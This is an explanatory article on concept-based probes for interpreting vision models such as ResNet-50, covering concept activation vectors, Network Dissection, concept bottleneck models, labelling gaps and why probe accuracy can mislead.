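# Limits of concept-based probes for interpreting vision models

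## How a concept probe works

A concept probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activity of a larger neural network to test whether a property people can name is detectable in that activity. The property, or *concept*, might be an object such as a car, a part such as a wheel, a texture such as stripes, or a colour. The network has usually been trained on another task, such as sorting photographs into a thousand categories, and its training labels need not mention the concept. If the probe can tell striped images from plain ones using only the numbers the network computes internally, those numbers carry information about stripes.

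Concept probes are appealing because an ordinary image classifier returns a label and no reasons. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, studied a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. They wanted to know whether it responded to the tiny aneurysms and laser scars that doctors use to judge the same images. Concept probes let researchers ask that question in medical terms. But it is easy to read too much into the results and conclude that a network "has" a concept or uses it to decide. Whether such a conclusion holds depends on the details of the procedure.

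### Layers, activations and feature maps

ResNet-50 is an image classifier that researchers often use as a test subject. Its input is a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. The photograph passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes new numbers from the output of earlier ones. The numbers that a layer computes for one image are called that layer's *activations*.

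Most of these layers are convolutional. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over its input and records how strongly the input matches it at each position. The resulting grid of values is a *feature map*. *Exposing Computer Generated Images by Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) gives the example of a kernel that specialises in circles. Its feature map shows where circles occur in the picture. A layer applies many kernels and produces one feature map for each. A *unit* is one kernel together with its map.

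Deeper in the network, the maps become coarser and more numerous. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) lists the sizes for ResNet-50: 256 maps of 28 by 28 cells early on, then 512 maps of the same size, then 1,024 maps of 14 by 14, and finally 2,048 maps of 7 by 7. The last stage holds 100,352 activations per image. The network then averages each 7 by 7 map to a single number, and a final layer turns the 2,048 averages into 1,000 class scores, which become probabilities (*Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images*, 2025).

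Only the 1,000 scores at the end come with names. A probe is an attempt to attach a name to something earlier.

### From labelled images to a direction

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) applied the standard procedure to ResNet-50 in *Probing the Probes*. For a concept such as "car", the analyst gathers images with and without cars, and these labelled images form the *probe dataset*. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues took theirs from Broden, a collection of photographs in which most labels mark the exact pixels a thing covers. They trained each probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without, and kept another 100 of each for testing. They did this for 148 kinds of object, leaving out any that appeared in fewer than 150 images or filled less than 1% of the picture.

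Kim and colleagues are less strict about the images, letting the user supply any set of examples and contrast it with random pictures. In one case, they linked the concept "arms" to the class "dumbbell" using only 30 images per concept from a search engine.

Next the analyst runs every image through the network, keeping its weights fixed, and saves the activations at one chosen layer. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues chose a layer near the end because information about whole objects tends to be concentrated there. Each image is now represented by a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with one dimension per activation. Kim and colleagues keep every cell of every feature map in the list. Alain and Bengio average each map first, which shortens the list to 2,048 numbers at the last stage but discards information about where things were in the image.

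The analyst then fits a *linear probe*, a classifier that predicts the concept from a weighted sum of the activations. The probe predicts "car" when **z** · **v** + *b* is above zero and "no car" when it is below, where **z** is the activations of one image, **v** is the weights and *b* is a constant. The analyst adjusts **v** and *b*, usually by logistic regression or a support vector machine, to classify as many training images as possible correctly.

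Suppose there are only two activations, and fitting gives **v** = (2, −1) and *b* = −1. An image with activations (3, 1) scores 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the probe predicts a car. An image with activations (1, 3) scores 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so the probe predicts no car. The points that score zero form a straight line, and **v** is perpendicular to it. In 100,352 dimensions the line becomes a hyperplane, but **v** is still the list of weights and still perpendicular to the boundary. This vector points in the direction in which the probe's score for "car" rises fastest. Kim and colleagues named it the *concept activation vector* (CAV) and used it to compute a TCAV score, the share of a class's images for which a small step along the CAV raises the model's score for that class.

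Fitting always returns some direction. Kim and colleagues warn that even a random set of images yields a CAV, because with 100 images in so many dimensions, a hyperplane can nearly always separate any half of them from the other half. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that all 148 of their probes sorted the training images perfectly but were right only 81% of the time on average on new images, where guessing gives 50%. Probes should therefore be judged only on new images, and a concept is *decodable* from a layer when a probe can predict it there on images not used in the fitting.

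Analysts often train probes for the same concept at several layers. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers that take readings throughout the network without disturbing it. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to decode at every layer they tested, while accuracy for objects and people increased with depth.

### Matching single units to concepts

A linear probe can combine every unit in a layer. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues instead tested whether any single unit picks out a concept. They built the Broden dataset for this purpose, with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and eleven colours.

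Their method involves no training. For each unit they find the activation value that it exceeds in only 0.5% of all positions across the dataset. They enlarge the unit's feature map to the size of the label mask and keep the regions above that value. This gives a mask *M* of where the unit is highly active, to set against the mask *L* of where people marked the concept. The score is the intersection over union:

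IoU = Σ |*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ |*M* ∪ *L*|

The numerator is the number of pixels that both masks cover, and the denominator is the number that at least one covers, both summed over all images with a label of the relevant category. A score of 1 would mean perfect overlap. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept when the score passes 0.04, which is lenient, since up to 96% of the combined area may then lie outside the overlap. They report that a different threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older classifier, human raters accepted 71% of the method's labels as descriptions of what the units responded to, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the method's labels, compared with 82% of those written by people, because Broden's words for colours and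 textures seldom fitted. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that any unit that matches a concept missing from Broden will score badly, however clear the concept.

Network Dissection tests whether a concept lines up with a single unit, while a linear probe tests whether it lines up with any direction in the space of units. An experiment in the Network Dissection paper shows how much this matters. It applied a random rotation to the space of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotation removed no information, because a network can undo it in the next step and classify exactly as before. A linear probe would also do exactly as well after the rotation, since rotating its weights restores the same sums. A linear probe can therefore detect a concept spread thinly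 over fifty units that Network Dissection misses.

Both methods examine a network after training. A *concept bottleneck model*, as described in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), is instead trained to predict a list of human-chosen concepts from the image, then predict the class from those concept predictions alone. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that because the image affects the answer only through the concepts, a user can replace a mistaken concept with its true value and get a new prediction.

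Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the general idea of probing to two 2015 studies of word embeddings. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes for image models in 2016, but used them to predict the network's own classes. Network Dissection followed in April 2017, and later that year Kim and colleagues replaced the classes with any concept for which a user could find examples. Researchers now also use linear probes to compare vision encoders, but they still use them for interpretation. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), for example, applies them at every stage of models that take both images and text.

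### Concepts first, or components first

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two broad ways to study a network's insides. In concept probing, an analyst proposes concepts that the network might use and looks for components that correspond to them. In the other approach, the analyst first splits the network into components, either neurons or directions found by an algorithm such as a sparse autoencoder, then works out what each one does and tests the answer.

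Starting from concepts lets the analyst ask a precise question, in terms the user understands, and get a number as the answer. But the analyst can find only what someone thought to look for and managed to label. Belinkov makes the same criticism of probes on language models, and adds that analysts tend to choose properties they already believe are relevant, which can bias their conclusions. Starting from components doesn't require a list of concepts, but it leaves the analyst with thousands of unnamed parts, any of which may respond to several unrelated things. Network Dissection falls between the two approaches. It starts with the network's own units but can describe them only with concepts from Broden's list.

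### Decodable, represented, used

Suppose the probe for "car" does well at some layer of ResNet-50. The experiment has tested only the probe's performance. Whether the layer represents cars, and whether the network recognises, for instance, a parking meter partly by the cars around it, are separate questions that need their own tests.

A concept is *decodable* if a probe can predict it from the model's activations on new images. The model *uses* the concept if changing how the concept is encoded changes the model's output. A probe can decode a concept that the model doesn't use, because later layers may not use the information the probe detects.

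What it takes for a model to *represent* a concept is partly a philosophical question. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* points out that people in machine learning often call any activation a representation. In that sense, the claim that a model represents a concept is empty. Harding sets out three conditions for a stronger sense. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. For example, the activations for a picture of a van might resemble those for a car, and later layers would then process the picture as though it showed a car. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions close to the first two but drops the third.

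The possibility of error helps distinguish what a network represents from what a probe can merely decode, which matters a good deal for vision. If a network encodes roads but has no separate encoding of cars, a car probe would still do fairly well, because most cars stand on roads. An image of an empty road can help separate the two cases. If the network's activations falsely represent a car, then the network represents cars and has made a mistake. If they correctly represent a road, then "car" was decodable even though the network never represented cars as such.

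Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show that a probe can decode information the model doesn't use, and that the model can use information the probe can't decode. They trained a vision transformer to count up to ten black squares and rectangles, until it made no errors. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. It also keeps a summary token, from which it computes the answer. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to predict the count from individual tokens. They also copied tokens from the processing of one image into that of another to see whether the answer changed.

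In the final layers, probes recovered the total count from the object tokens with over 90% accuracy, yet copying those tokens into another image had no effect on the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on object tokens, but copying the tokens did affect the answer. When Huang and Chang replaced a square's token in a one-object image with the same square's token from a two-object image, the model's answer changed from one to two.

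They checked the pattern on only 20 pairs of very artificial images, all from one model. The probes were also trained on only about 750 images, while each token has 768 activations, so the weak scores in the middle layers may be partly due to a shortage of data. That shortage does not explain the other half of the result, that information a probe could decode almost perfectly made no difference to the output. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses about what a network uses, and confirming those hypotheses with experiments that change the activations.

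### What high and low accuracy support

High accuracy on new images is evidence that some weighted sum of the layer's activations correlates with the label on images like those in the probe dataset. Belinkov stresses that the accuracy depends on the probe, the probe dataset, the model and the model's training data. He asks how to interpret a score of 87.8 with nothing to compare it to.

One useful comparison is with an untrained copy of the same network, because probes can do surprisingly well on random weights. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% before the network had been trained. A probe's success on a trained network therefore does not show that the network learned the concept in training. The concept may also be irrelevant to the network's task. Belinkov describes an experiment he ran with Ravichander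 and Hovy on language models, in which a property had the same value in every training example and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property.

Low accuracy supports fewer conclusions than high accuracy, because a probe can fail even when the information is in the network, though Belinkov quotes early papers that took failure as a sign that the information was absent. The probe may have been trained on too few images or on poor labels, or the information may be at a different layer. It may also be at the chosen layer in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code. The page contains all the information in the photograph, but a person could not quickly recognize the lion from it.

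Their results for ResNet-50 make the same point with numbers. A probe for the 1,000 classes was wrong on 99% of images at the input, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. Layers cannot add information about the image, only rearrange or lose it, so whatever the last probe found was already in the pixels where the first one failed. (Part of that first failure comes from the averaging, which reduces a photograph to its mean red, green and blue.)

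Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes for 112 human-named attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, to a standard bird classifier. They found that the probes were wrong on 9.3% of attributes, compared with about 3% for their concept bottleneck models. They fairly concluded that one cannot easily interpret the standard model through such concepts. But the model still had most of the attribute information. It named the correct species for more than four in five birds, and Koh and colleagues had given all birds of a species the same attributes. A lookup table from species to attributes would therefore have recovered most of what the probes missed, since even when the model named the wrong species, it usually chose a similar one.

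## Choosing and labelling the concepts in advance

Before an analyst can fit a probe, someone must think of the concept, define it well enough for people or software to sort images by it, and find correctly labelled images that show it. A failure at any of these steps doesn't show up in the results. If the analyst never tests for a concept, it gets no score at all, rather than a low one, and the results for the other concepts still look complete.

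Sharkey and colleagues count the need to choose concepts in advance among the two main weaknesses of probing, because a probe can find only concepts that analysts were already looking for. As one example of how differently networks and people see, they cite an image model that recognised fish by the fingers of the people holding them. Fingers are easy to define and photograph, but few people would list them as a concept for identifying fish. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a language model draw up concept lists. Their prompt included a sample answer for things commonly seen around a tench, a freshwater fish, which listed a pond, fish, a net, a rod, a reel, a hook and bait, but not hands.

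### When the right concept is not on the list

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured what an analyst loses by leaving out the concept a network relies on. They trained a network to sort hand X-rays by age group, with a hospital's tag pasted onto every pre-puberty image. The network learned to rely on the tag. They counted a network as reliant only if adding the tag to images from other age groups made it classify more than 85% of them as pre-puberty.

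They then computed TCAV scores for a set of clinical concepts. When they included the tag as a concept, the scores showed that the network relied on it. When they left it out, a statistical test could not distinguish this network's concept scores from those of a normal network. They failed to detect a blurred background, planted in the same way, even when they tested for it, so thinking of the right concept is necessary but not always enough.

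They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. For a classifier with a planted shortcut, people who saw TCAV scores gave a median rating of 2 if the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts, and 3 if not. People who saw no explanation gave it a median of 4, with or without the warning. Unwarned people who saw TCAV scores were a little more cautious than those who saw no explanation, but they didn't reject the model.

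*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports that explanations not based on concepts, such as heatmaps, contained traces of a shortcut that nobody had specified, though a person could not always see them. Concept-based explanations did worst in its tests and helped only on images that contained the planted artifact.

### When the labels do not fit

Some concepts on the list have no clear boundary. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) used an extension of Network Dissection that describes a unit by a combination of concepts, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". They compared human labels for ADE20K, a collection of photographs of scenes, with labels from a segmentation model, which marks the region of an image that fits a given word. The method described one unit as "CD player" with the human labels and "video player" with the model's.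 Other mismatches involved cushions and pillows, or mountains and hills. Neither labeller is plainly wrong in such cases. People don't agree on where a hill ends and a mountain begins, so a probe for "mountain" learns whichever boundary its annotators used.

Other concepts are clear enough but missing from the dataset's labels. Another unit in the same network seemed to respond to shop windows, for which ADE20K has no label. With either set of labels, the method matched the unit to related concepts such as "trade name", presumably because shop windows often have names on them. When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing words to the list and had the segmentation model label the images again, the overlap between the description and the unit's activity rose.

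A high score does not rule out this kind of error. La Rosa and Gilpin also took a network trained only to tell bird species apart and matched its units to ADE20K's concepts. One of the best matches was "pool table", although the bird photographs contain no pool tables. Its intersection over union was 0.328, far above the 0.04 that Bau and colleagues required of a detector. The method returns the best match on the list, and ADE20K's list was made for scenes such as rooms and streets, so the best match for a bird unit may be furniture. A hundred people rated how relevant the explanations were to the bird task. Explanations based on ADE20K averaged 1.5 out of 5, while those based on a list written for birds averaged 4.3.

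### Different images, different explanations

Two datasets that both contain a concept can still lead to different conclusions about the same network. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) took a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene and explained it once with 19,733 images from ADE20K and once with 10,103 from Pascal, a collection of everyday photographs. Both datasets are part of Broden, so many studies mix them without comment.

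The simplest of the three methods was a logistic regression that predicts the network's answer from the concepts people had labelled in each image, with a penalty that keeps the list of concepts short. For "hockey arena", the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when the labels came from ADE20K, but plaything and road when they came from Pascal. Only the Pascal explanation for "corn field" included dogs.

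Network Dissection's labels also often changed with the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 units with both ADE20K and Pascal, and 60 of them got very different names. One unit was labelled "pool table" using ADE20K and "horse" using Pascal. A unit can respond to several unrelated things, but that probably doesn't explain most of the differences, because the name from one dataset usually scored below the 0.04 threshold on the other.

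The third method was the CAV. For each of 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the two datasets, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted one vector per dataset and computed the cosine similarity of the pair, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average was below 0.1, and two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions also score close to 0. Yet the vectors could still detect their concepts. The probe for "rock" ranked a random image with rocks above a random image without them 93% of the time in ADE20K and 83% of the time in Pascal, although the cosine similarity of the two "rock" vectors was −0.02.

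Some of that disagreement is probably noise, since even two probes fitted to different samples of one dataset would not match exactly. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that much of it comes from differences in what the datasets contain. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but 0.5% of ADE20K's. They recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, but admit that few labelled datasets exist. They also tested each method on only one kind of network, so the size of the effect in other kinds is uncertain.

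Their comparison changes the photographs, the list of concepts and the annotators at once. Later work has begun to separate these changes. La Rosa and Gilpin kept ADE20K's photographs and concept list but replaced the human labels with a segmentation model's. For the units' strongest activations, the two sets of explanations shared 56% of their concepts. The average overlap scores were about equal, 0.070 with human labels and 0.079 with the model's, so they give no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

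In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) re-examined the use of CAVs on a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer, and found that the choice of negative images, those without the concept, could also substantially change what a CAV meant. This is to be expected, because a probe learns whatever separates the two sets of images, and the analyst's label describes only one of them.

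### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network first recognises a bed and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this is implausible if beds are harder to recognise than bedrooms. To test whether concepts are harder to recognise than scenes, they trained linear classifiers for Broden's concepts on the activations of a standard network and compared their performance with that of the scene classifier on its own classes. They scored both by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the true examples above the rest, and adjusted the scores for differences in how often each concept or class appears.

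The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. On a dataset of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for attributes such as wing colour and 65.9% for species. For all ten scenes examined, another concept-based method gave explanations that included at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself. It explained "bathroom" (43.3%) by toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). Its explanation for "physics lab" included bicycles and sewing machines.

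Differences in scoring could explain most of the gap between the very low figure for bird attributes and the result from Koh and colleagues, whose probes were wrong on only 9.3% of them. Suppose one bird in 200 has a red wing, and a detector finds 90% of those birds but wrongly flags 9% of the others. It is wrong on only about 9% of all birds, but fewer than 5% of the birds it flags have a red wing.

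The comparison between concepts and classes is somewhat uneven. The scene classifier had a whole network trained for its classes, while each concept had one linear layer trained on activations learned for another purpose, though activations from a network trained on scenes gave similar results. A network might also make good use of a rough bed detector that scores badly by itself. So the result doesn't prove that the network ignores beds, but it does show that we can't assume the network uses them. Ramaswamy and colleagues propose using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, which they call a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation.

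### How many concepts people can handle

One response to missing concepts is to use a longer list. Network Dissection, for example, uses all 1,197 concepts in Broden. But people have to read the resulting explanations, and Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well they cope. They recruited 125 participants online, most with little knowledge of machine learning, and showed each one ten photographs. Three groups ticked the concepts they could see, and an explanation with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, depending on the group, turned the ticks into scores for four possible scenes. A fourth group saw no concepts and guessed the network's answer from ten example images of each scene.

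| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts present that participants recognised | Match with the network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

For the three concept groups, the last column shows how often the scene that scored highest, based on the participant's ticks, was the network's answer. Guessing would give 25%. With longer lists, people took more time and missed more, but the final match barely changed. Concepts did only slightly better than examples. Individual results varied so much (standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points) that the small differences in that column mean little.

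Ramaswamy and colleagues set a limit of 32 concepts, based mostly on people's stated preferences. When told how much accuracy each extra concept would add, 82% chose an explanation with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. An engineer looking for a fault might well accept more. The limit applies only to how many concepts an explanation should show, so an analyst can test thousands and report twenty, provided that the selection doesn't leave out the one that matters.

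### An unlabelled concept is not an absent one

A probe needs negative examples, which usually come from images that lack the concept's label. But an image may lack the label "bicycle" either because it contains no bicycle or because nobody checked for one.

Shi and colleagues built a concept bottleneck model for ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in a thousand categories, using a vocabulary of 4,751 concepts. They labelled the training images with OWLv2, an object detector that accepts written descriptions, but checked each image only for the concepts listed for its class. They labelled every other concept zero, the same label they used for concepts that the detector checked for and did not detect.

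People then checked 453 image-concept pairs drawn from 151 images. Where the detector had reported a concept, they agreed 90.7% of the time. The audit also covered concepts that the detector had never looked for but that the trained model rated highly, and 72.9% of these were in the image. That rate doesn't apply to all unqueried concepts, because it covers only those the model rated highly, but it shows that many of the zero labels were wrong.

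Shi and colleagues also trained a version that ignores the unqueried concepts instead of counting them as absent. Its accuracy on ImageNet's categories was 81.4%, compared with 81.9% for the version that counts them as absent, but on average 106 more of the unqueried concepts per image were active above a fixed threshold. Measuring class accuracy would not have revealed this difference. They recommend treating a concept as unknown when nobody has checked for it.

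A small calculation shows what missing labels do to a probe's score. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 images contain a bicycle, but annotators labelled only 120 of them. A perfect detector flags all 200. The labels confirm 120 of these and count the other 80 as false alarms. They also confirm the 800 images that the detector left alone. Its scores are:

accuracy = (120 + 800) / 1,000 = 92%

precision = 120 / 200 = 60%

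An analyst who saw a precision of 60% would conclude that the detector is wrong two times in five, when it is never wrong. A detector that always answers no would get an accuracy of 88%, only four points less than the perfect one. A detector that finds only the 120 labelled bicycles, perhaps because they are the large ones in the foreground, would miss 80 bicycles but score 100% on both measures, so it would rank above the perfect detector.

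The same gaps in the labels distort training. If the analyst draws 50 negative images from the 880 without a label, an average of four or five will contain a bicycle, and fitting will push the CAV away from whatever those images share with the positives.

The effect of missing labels also depends on how they went missing. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* simulates incomplete labelling by deleting labels at random, keeping as few as 3% of them. Random gaps cause fewer problems because the remaining labels are still a representative sample. In the ImageNet example, the gaps depended on the class, so a concept could be labelled in every image of one class and in none of another. A probe trained on such labels can do well by recognising the class rather than the concept.

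Scores differ in how strongly they react to bad labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes testing this by removing correct labels or adding false ones and checking whether the score for a good description drops. Accuracy changes little when a concept is rare. If 1% of images contain the concept and annotators miss half of those, a perfect detector's accuracy falls from 100% to 99.5%, while its precision falls to 50%.

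### Getting concepts and labels from text

Much of this trouble comes from the work of labelling, which vision-language models such as CLIP can now reduce. These models consist of an image network and a text network, trained together on captioned pictures so that a picture and a matching text get similar vectors. An analyst can type "red food" and get a vector without collecting any pictures of red food.

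That vector comes from CLIP, but the analyst wants to study another network. In *Text2Concept*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) connect the two networks with a linear map. They pass ordinary ImageNet photographs through both networks and fit the map to predict CLIP's vector for each photograph from the other network's activations. They then put the concept into several stock phrases ("a photo of ..."), average CLIP's vectors for these phrases, and measure how similar each photograph's mapped activations are to that average.

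Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, fit the map in the other direction, from CLIP into the network under study, so that it turns a text vector **t** into a CAV:

**v** = *h*(**t**)

They also fit a return map *g* and require *g*(*h*(**t**)) to be close to **t**. Without this requirement, training would use only images, and *h* might handle text badly. They use the network's last layer before the class scores. Each score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so multiplying **v** by the weights gives the score's sensitivity to the concept, again without any images. *LG-CAV* (2024) also uses a vision-language model to guide CAV training.

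After the map is fitted, adding a concept only requires typing it. The vectors are also reasonably accurate. Moayeri and colleagues tested 28 attributes on a dataset with human labels, using the labels only to check the results. On average, the method ranked a random image with the attribute above a random image without it about 80% of the time.

The gain is clearest when the list of concepts can be long. Nicolson and colleagues filtered a set of chest X-rays so that every patient with a collapsed lung also had a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, and trained a network on it. They used 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports as concepts and ranked them by how sensitive the network was to each. Of the top 50 sentences for collapsed lung, 44 mentioned devices, compared with 13 for a network trained on the full data.

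Drawing the list of concepts from radiologists' reports partly answers Adebayo and colleagues. The list included support devices without anyone having to add them, because radiologists had already written about them. But radiologists have little reason to mention a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, so a list drawn from their reports would probably have missed the shortcut in the earlier experiment.

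Text-derived vectors introduce their own errors. For X-rays with no abnormality, one of the network's top sentences was about a fractured wire in the breastbone. Nicolson and colleagues give three possible reasons for such results: the network may really use an unexpected feature, the map from CLIP may be inaccurate, or the sensitivities may be noisy. They couldn't tell which applied, and only the first would be a discovery about the network.

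The map also limits which CAVs a text description can produce. In the version of CLIP that Nicolson and colleagues used for ordinary photographs, vectors have 512 numbers, while the ResNet-50 activations they studied have 2,048. A linear map from the smaller space covers at most a 512-dimensional subspace of the larger one, so no wording can produce a CAV outside it.

Software that labels images from text also makes systematic mistakes. Shi and colleagues tested the detector OWLv2 on 236 pairs of phrases about photographs, such as "dog jumping to catch a frisbee" and "dog resting beside a frisbee", where only one phrase was true. It accepted 99.6% of the true phrases and 97% of the false ones. Its answers evidently depended on the objects named and very little on the verb. GPT-4o, a general model that handles text and images, accepted 19% of the false phrases, though the test may favour it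 because it also helped to write the phrases. A probe trained on the detector's labels for "jumping to catch a frisbee" would mostly detect dogs near frisbees.

Using a language model to generate the list does not settle which concepts belong on it. Shi and colleagues generated a vocabulary for the same hundred classes five times, and the average overlap between pairs of lists was 0.48, on a scale where 1 means that every concept has a close match in the other list. An analyst who runs the same prompt twice may therefore test a noticeably different set of concepts.

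### Properties without a name

All of these methods assume the concept has a name or at least a description. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that many of the concepts machines use have neither. Their best evidence comes from board games. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with a move against the champion Lee Sedol, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the move reflected a general pattern people had not thought of. Kim and other researchers later extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for such concepts so that people stop mistaking them for the nearest human idea.

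Hewitt and colleagues grant that existing words may be able to describe anything if the description is long enough, but they argue that long descriptions are too clumsy to reason with, as if one had to define "house" at every mention. For text-derived CAVs, a long description also helps only if the model turns it into an accurate vector, and OWLv2 struggled even with a six-word phrase about a dog.

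Their position paper doesn't measure how many nameless concepts a vision model has, but some candidates are easy to find, such as the faint traces a camera leaves in its photographs. Labelled images have an advantage over text here, because an analyst who knows which camera took each picture can sort the pictures and train a probe on a difference that nobody can see or describe. Without such a record, the analyst can't build the probe from either images or text, and has to find directions in the network's activations and then work out what they mean.

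## Fitting the probe and what its accuracy hides

After choosing a concept and collecting correctly labelled images, an analyst still has to use them to find a direction for the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted each of their probes to only 100 photographs, each represented by 100,352 activations (2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells). Each probe therefore has about a thousand adjustable weights per training image, so a perfect fit to those images is not evidence that it has found the concept.

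### Why the training images always separate

To sort the training images correctly, it is enough to find weights **v** and a constant *b* that satisfy

**z**ᵢ · **v** + *b* = *y*ᵢ

for every image *i*, where *y*ᵢ is 1 if the image shows the concept and −1 if it does not. This is a system of 100 linear equations with 100,353 unknowns. It has a solution for any labels at all, provided that the points are in general position, which here means that none of the equations is a combination of the others. With only two activations, the images are points on a sheet of paper, and a straight line can split three of them in any way one likes unless they lie in a row. Four points are too many. If they form a square and opposite corners share a label, no line separates the labels. In *d* dimensions the limit is *d* + 1 points.

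Pooling replaces each 7 by 7 map with a single number, leaving 2,048 activations. Fitting 100 images still means solving 100 equations with 2,049 unknowns, so the probe can still fit any labels, even a few hundred assigned by coin toss. This guarantee ends only above 2,049 images, and even with 4,098 images in general position, half of all possible labellings are separable.

Only accuracy on new images counts, because a probe fitted to coin-toss labels could only guess the labels of photographs it had not seen. For a single concept, even this accuracy is approximate. With the 200 test images that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used, a probe that only guesses will score above 57% about one time in forty, and a measured accuracy of 81% has a standard error of nearly three percentage points. Chance affects their average over 148 concepts much less.

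The surplus of weights also means that a huge number of directions fit the training images equally well, so the choice between them depends on something other than the images. When a hyperplane separates the classes perfectly, logistic regression can always improve its fit by making **v** longer, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction is meaningful. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that plain gradient descent moves towards the direction with the widest gap between the two sets of images, as a support vector machine does, while Adam, another common optimiser, reaches a noticeably different direction. The direction a probe finds for "car" therefore depends partly on the optimiser.

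The CAV also depends on which negative images are drawn. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that when the positive images are fixed, and under fairly mild conditions, the variance of the CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random negatives. They found roughly that pattern for striped, zigzagged and dotted textures in ResNet-50. Using four times as many negatives halves the typical deviation, and random photographs are easy to obtain, so this kind of noise is easy to reduce. But the proof assumes that the CAV converges to some limiting direction, and it doesn't establish whether that direction represents stripes or something that tends to accompany them.

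### Three ways to compute a direction

Logistic regression adjusts **v** and *b* to minimise

*L* = − mean⁺ log σ(**z** · **v** + *b*) − mean⁻ log(1 − σ(**z** · **v** + *b*))

where mean⁺ and mean⁻ are averages over the images with and without the concept, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a score into a probability. The loss falls whenever the two sets move further apart, and it makes no difference whether the car or the road underneath is responsible.

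A simpler method doesn't fit anything. It averages the activations of each set and subtracts:

**v** = **μ**⁺ − **μ**⁻

To classify an image, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues project it onto **v** and check which side of the midpoint between the two averages it falls on. *ConEx* (2026), a method for highlighting the parts of an image that matter to a classifier, also uses this difference of means, on the grounds that it is more robust to perturbations than a support vector machine.

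The two methods can disagree even with unlimited data, and *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) explains why. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first rises by 1 when a car is present, and both also rise and fall by the same amount with the brightness of the photograph. If average brightness is the same in photographs with and without cars, the difference of means is (1, 0). The best classifier has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second activation from the first cancels the brightness and leaves only the car signal. The two directions are 45 degrees apart. The classifier's weights detect cars better, but (1, 0) more accurately describes what a car does to the activations, because a car raises the first and leaves the second unchanged.

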